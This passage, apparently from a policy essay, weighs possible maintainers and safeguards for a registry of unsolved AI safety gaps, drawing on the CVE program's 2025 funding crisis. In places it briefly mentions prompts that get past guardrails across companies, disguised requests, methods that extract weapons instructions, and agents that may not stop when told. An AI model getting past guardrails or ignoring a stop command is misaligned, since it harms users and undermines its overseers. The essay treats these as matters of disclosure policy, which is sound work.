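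### An independent foundation

The board members who launched the CVE Foundation in April 2025 had spent a year preparing, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*. In its launch statement, the CVE Foundation (2025) called the existing arrangement a "single point of failure" and promised to remove it. Brian Behlendorf, an open-source developer, expressed the same idea by calling for a "Redundant Array of Independent Donors", a pun on disk arrays that keep working when one disk breaks (in a message by Johansson, 2025, in *CVE program averts swift end*).

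The arithmetic partly supports Behlendorf. Suppose a single sponsor has a 20% chance of leaving each year. If five equal sponsors each have that same chance and decide independently, there is about a 0.03% chance that all of them leave in the same year, but a 67% chance that at least one does. The maintainer would therefore trade a 20% yearly risk of losing all funding for more frequent, smaller shortfalls and a lot of fundraising. In AI safety, the sponsors' decisions would not be independent, because a few large funders pay for much of the work and often react to the same news.

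The foundation's funding remains unproven. In autumn 2025 its treasurer, Pete Allor, told CyberScoop that it had one backer, that others would go public within weeks, and that it was planning for a "low eight-figure" budget. Estimates of what CISA was spending ranged from $25 million to $60 million a year. Tom Alrich, a supporter, wrote on the OWASP list that the foundation already had enough pledges to pay for MITRE's whole contract. CISA's renegotiated contract then secured CVE's funding, so the pledges were never tested.

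Josh Bressers replied to Alrich that the foundation had been "misleading, enigmatic, and evasive" and that the people responsible for the state of CVE were unlikely to fix it. He also thought the foundation was violating the CVE trademark, and that donors would disappear if anyone sued. Alrich answered that the foundation had gone public in a hurry because of the crisis, and that its leaders had long pressed MITRE to improve but never controlled the contract. A new foundation for AI safety gaps could avoid much of this quarrel by publishing its donors, budget and rules before asking anyone to trust it.

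Allor also wants governments to fund the registry without getting a veto. This would protect it from political pressure, but a government might not pay on those terms. Leiserson and colleagues instead want governments to share control, because only governments are likely to set up a serious rival if they feel left out.

### A global catalogue and Europe's databases

They propose a Global Vulnerability Catalog, run by a new legal entity and funded by several governments, companies and charities. It would take over every CVE record, but would only give each vulnerability a unique number and maintain a catalogue that anyone can search. National or regional programs would do the rest, such as translating records, warning about attacks in their own region and helping local companies disclose flaws.

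The case for a single catalogue dates to the 1999 paper that introduced CVE. The paper described a flaw from 1991 that one database called "nfs-guess", a second called "NFS file handle guessing check", and a third included in an advisory about several flaws. Defenders had to read all three descriptions to tell that they described the same flaw.

Europe has tried two approaches. ENISA runs the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which uses CVE numbers and adds its own information, much as the institute recommends. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre runs GCVE, which recognises existing CVE numbers but also lets independent organisations issue new ones without a central authority's permission. GCVE could keep operating if CVE collapsed. Leiserson and colleagues object that GCVE gives up the main benefit of CVE, because two organisations can each number the same flaw and nobody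 has the authority to merge the entries.

Europe is also gaining influence inside CVE. In November 2025 ENISA became one of the bodies that oversee groups of numbering authorities. It told the August 2026 conference that it wanted the same top-level rank as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are in Europe. Europe's growing role has spread some of the responsibility without a new treaty or catalogue, although the US still pays for the program.

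A body run by many governments would have more legitimacy abroad than any single country's agency. But it would be slow if members had to agree on each entry, and a member might try to block an entry that made its own laboratories look bad. The members could approve only the budget and the rules, and let specialists decide each entry's status.

A small shared core with separate services around it would suit AI safety, whoever maintains the registry. The core would hold each gap's number, description, status and date of last check. A funder could then add its own priorities and a national agency its own severity ratings, and both would still identify a gap by the same number, such as EG-112.

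### A university group or volunteers

Universities have the specialists a gap registry needs and no AI models of their own to defend, though AI companies fund some of their researchers. But academics win grants and promotions mainly by publishing new papers, so they have less reason to do this work. A university could reduce this problem by creating a permanent post to maintain the registry, perhaps in its library, where looking after records is part of the normal work. The institutions behind the longest-lived biological databases do much the same.

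Volunteers cost the least and often care the most. Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems has adapted faster than most paid projects, and OWASP's volunteers have maintained a list for over 20 years despite disputes about vendors. But volunteers choose what to work on, so a registry that relies on them needs at least one paid person to do the checks nobody enjoys.

Paid programs also depend on volunteers, sometimes without acknowledging it. Leiserson and colleagues found that the most popular way to submit CVE records was a web form that a volunteer maintained on GitHub and that the CVE program neither ran nor supervised. If that volunteer had stopped maintaining it, a program costing tens of millions of dollars a year would have had to find a replacement quickly.

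### Proposals for AI flaws

CVE does not fit AI flaws well. Leiserson and colleagues ask whether a language model's flaw should get a CVE number if it comes from inadequate training rather than a coding mistake. For example, when a model gives dangerous advice because someone asked politely, there is no faulty line of code to fix.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, sets out the most detailed plan for handling such flaws. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including ones unrelated to hacking, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would then pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The centre matters because a prompt that gets past one company's guardrails often works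 on other companies' models, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell.

Such a centre would be a useful partner for a gap registry. If the centre kept receiving reports of the same kind of flaw and no company could fix it, the registry's maintainer could open an entry for that class of attack. The centre would not replace the registry, since nobody can report an unsolved mathematical problem or a missing test as a flaw in a product.

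*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a US centre with a narrower purpose. The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, would spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Companies share such warnings more readily when the law protects them from being sued for it. DiMolfetta reports that the current US protections for sharing cyber threat data last until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035.

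In July 2026 the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software, so it would not fill the gap that Longpre and colleagues describe.

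The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test AI models, could maintain part of a gap registry. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. The American centre, part of NIST, tests commercial models, by agreement with the companies, for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The British institute covers similar dangers and also studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

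The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both see evidence that the public doesn't, so they could confirm that a private test exists without revealing its questions. Making either of them the sole maintainer would be riskier. Each changed its name and emphasis within two years of opening, and companies that cooperate voluntarily might share less with an institute that published their gaps. The US center's parent agency, NIST, also can't keep up with the vulnerability database it already runs.

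### Safeguards that work under any maintainer

Any candidate could fail, so it helps to decide in advance what happens then. *Principles for Open Scholarly Infrastructures* (Bilder, Lin and Neylon, 2015) offers rules for this, written for shared services that researchers depend on, such as the systems that give papers permanent identifiers. The table applies the most relevant rules to a gap registry.

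| Principle | What the maintainer would do | Trouble it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Open data and software | Let anyone reuse the entries, their history and the code | A maintainer who stops or does the work badly |
| Available data | Publish a complete copy every month | Loss of live data, as when Papers with Code closed |
| A reserve | Save enough to run for a year | CVE's single day of notice in 2025 |
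| Lasting income for lasting work | Use grants to build new features, not to pay for routine checks | Databases that close when a grant ends |
| A plan for closure | Name a successor and a notice period | Websites that stay up after the upkeep has stopped |
| Control by users | Give no single group a majority | Suspicion of vendors, as at OWASP in 2017 |

The reserve works well with several sponsors. If a registry costs $400,000 a year and five sponsors pay $80,000 each, a reserve of one year's costs could cover one missing sponsor's share for five years. If all five left at once, the reserve would last a year, which is long enough to look for a new host.

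The rule about lasting income is the hardest to follow, because most money for AI safety projects comes as grants with an end date. Bilder and colleagues suggest charging for services and keeping the data free. For example, a maintainer might charge a large funder for a yearly report on the gaps that funder cares about, while still letting anyone read every entry.

The right to copy a registry also makes its maintainer more accountable, because unhappy users can leave and take the entries with them. Ben Edwards of the security company Bitsight told CyberScoop that another organisation could take over CVE partly because so much of its data and software is already open. But open data may not be enough, as the dispute over the CVE trademark shows. A successor with every entry but no right to the name would have to persuade thousands of users that its list was the real one. The founding agreement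 should therefore specify who gets the name and web address if the maintainer fails.

Copying a registry makes it easier to end up with two competing lists, which Leiserson and colleagues fear. The copy's maintainer could limit the damage by keeping the original numbers for existing entries and using a new prefix for new ones. EG-112 would then refer to the same gap in both lists, even if the two maintainers later disagreed about its status.

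### Which entries should be public

A list of attack classes with no good defence would help researchers choose what to work on, but it would also help attackers. Rhodes-Brandon had a similar worry about a public list of who works on what.

In most cases, publishing a gap carries little danger. Attackers already know about prompt injection, for example, and an entry recording that no complete defence exists would add little to what they can learn from an OWASP list. Secrecy also makes the registry harder to maintain, because outsiders can't correct entries they can't see, and funders can't pay researchers to close gaps they don't know about.

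Some findings are more dangerous. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, after telling the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic methods. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and replacing a weak method everywhere can take years. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the findings.

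In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weakness, secrecy gives defenders some time but does not remove the danger, and they need research to use that time well.

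The companies' position and Goldwasser's are partly compatible, because a finding can be restricted without stopping the work that led to it. A registry can similarly separate the existence of a gap from the instructions for exploiting it. It can publish "No public test measures whether agents stop when told to" in full. It can usually publish "A certain kind of disguised request still gets past most guardrails", leaving out the wording of the requests. It should keep a method that reliably gets weapons instructions out of current models restricted until the companies have had a chance to respond.

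For a restricted entry, the maintainer could still publish a number, a broad category, the name of whoever approved the restriction and the date it ends, perhaps 90 days later. On that date, someone would have to publish the details or give a reason to restrict them for another 90 days. Without an end date, restricted entries would probably pile up, since keeping one secret takes no effort and nobody outside can complain that it is stale. In a very small field, even the broad category could hint at the details, so a few entries might need to stay completely hidden.

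The monthly public copy would leave out the restricted details, so a second institution should also hold them in case the first one closes. Both institutions should store as little as possible, because a collection of working attacks would be an obvious target for hackers. Often the affected company could keep the details, and the registry would need only a contact there.

The choice of maintainer matters most for restricted entries. Volunteers may have no way to vet readers, and an industry consortium might restrict an entry because it is embarrassing. A government agency can protect secrets, but governments keep some software flaws secret so their spies can use them, and researchers abroad might refuse to report a dangerous gap to a foreign government. A maintainer could ask a small panel from several countries to approve each restriction, and let the panel publish any entry withheld without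 a good reason.
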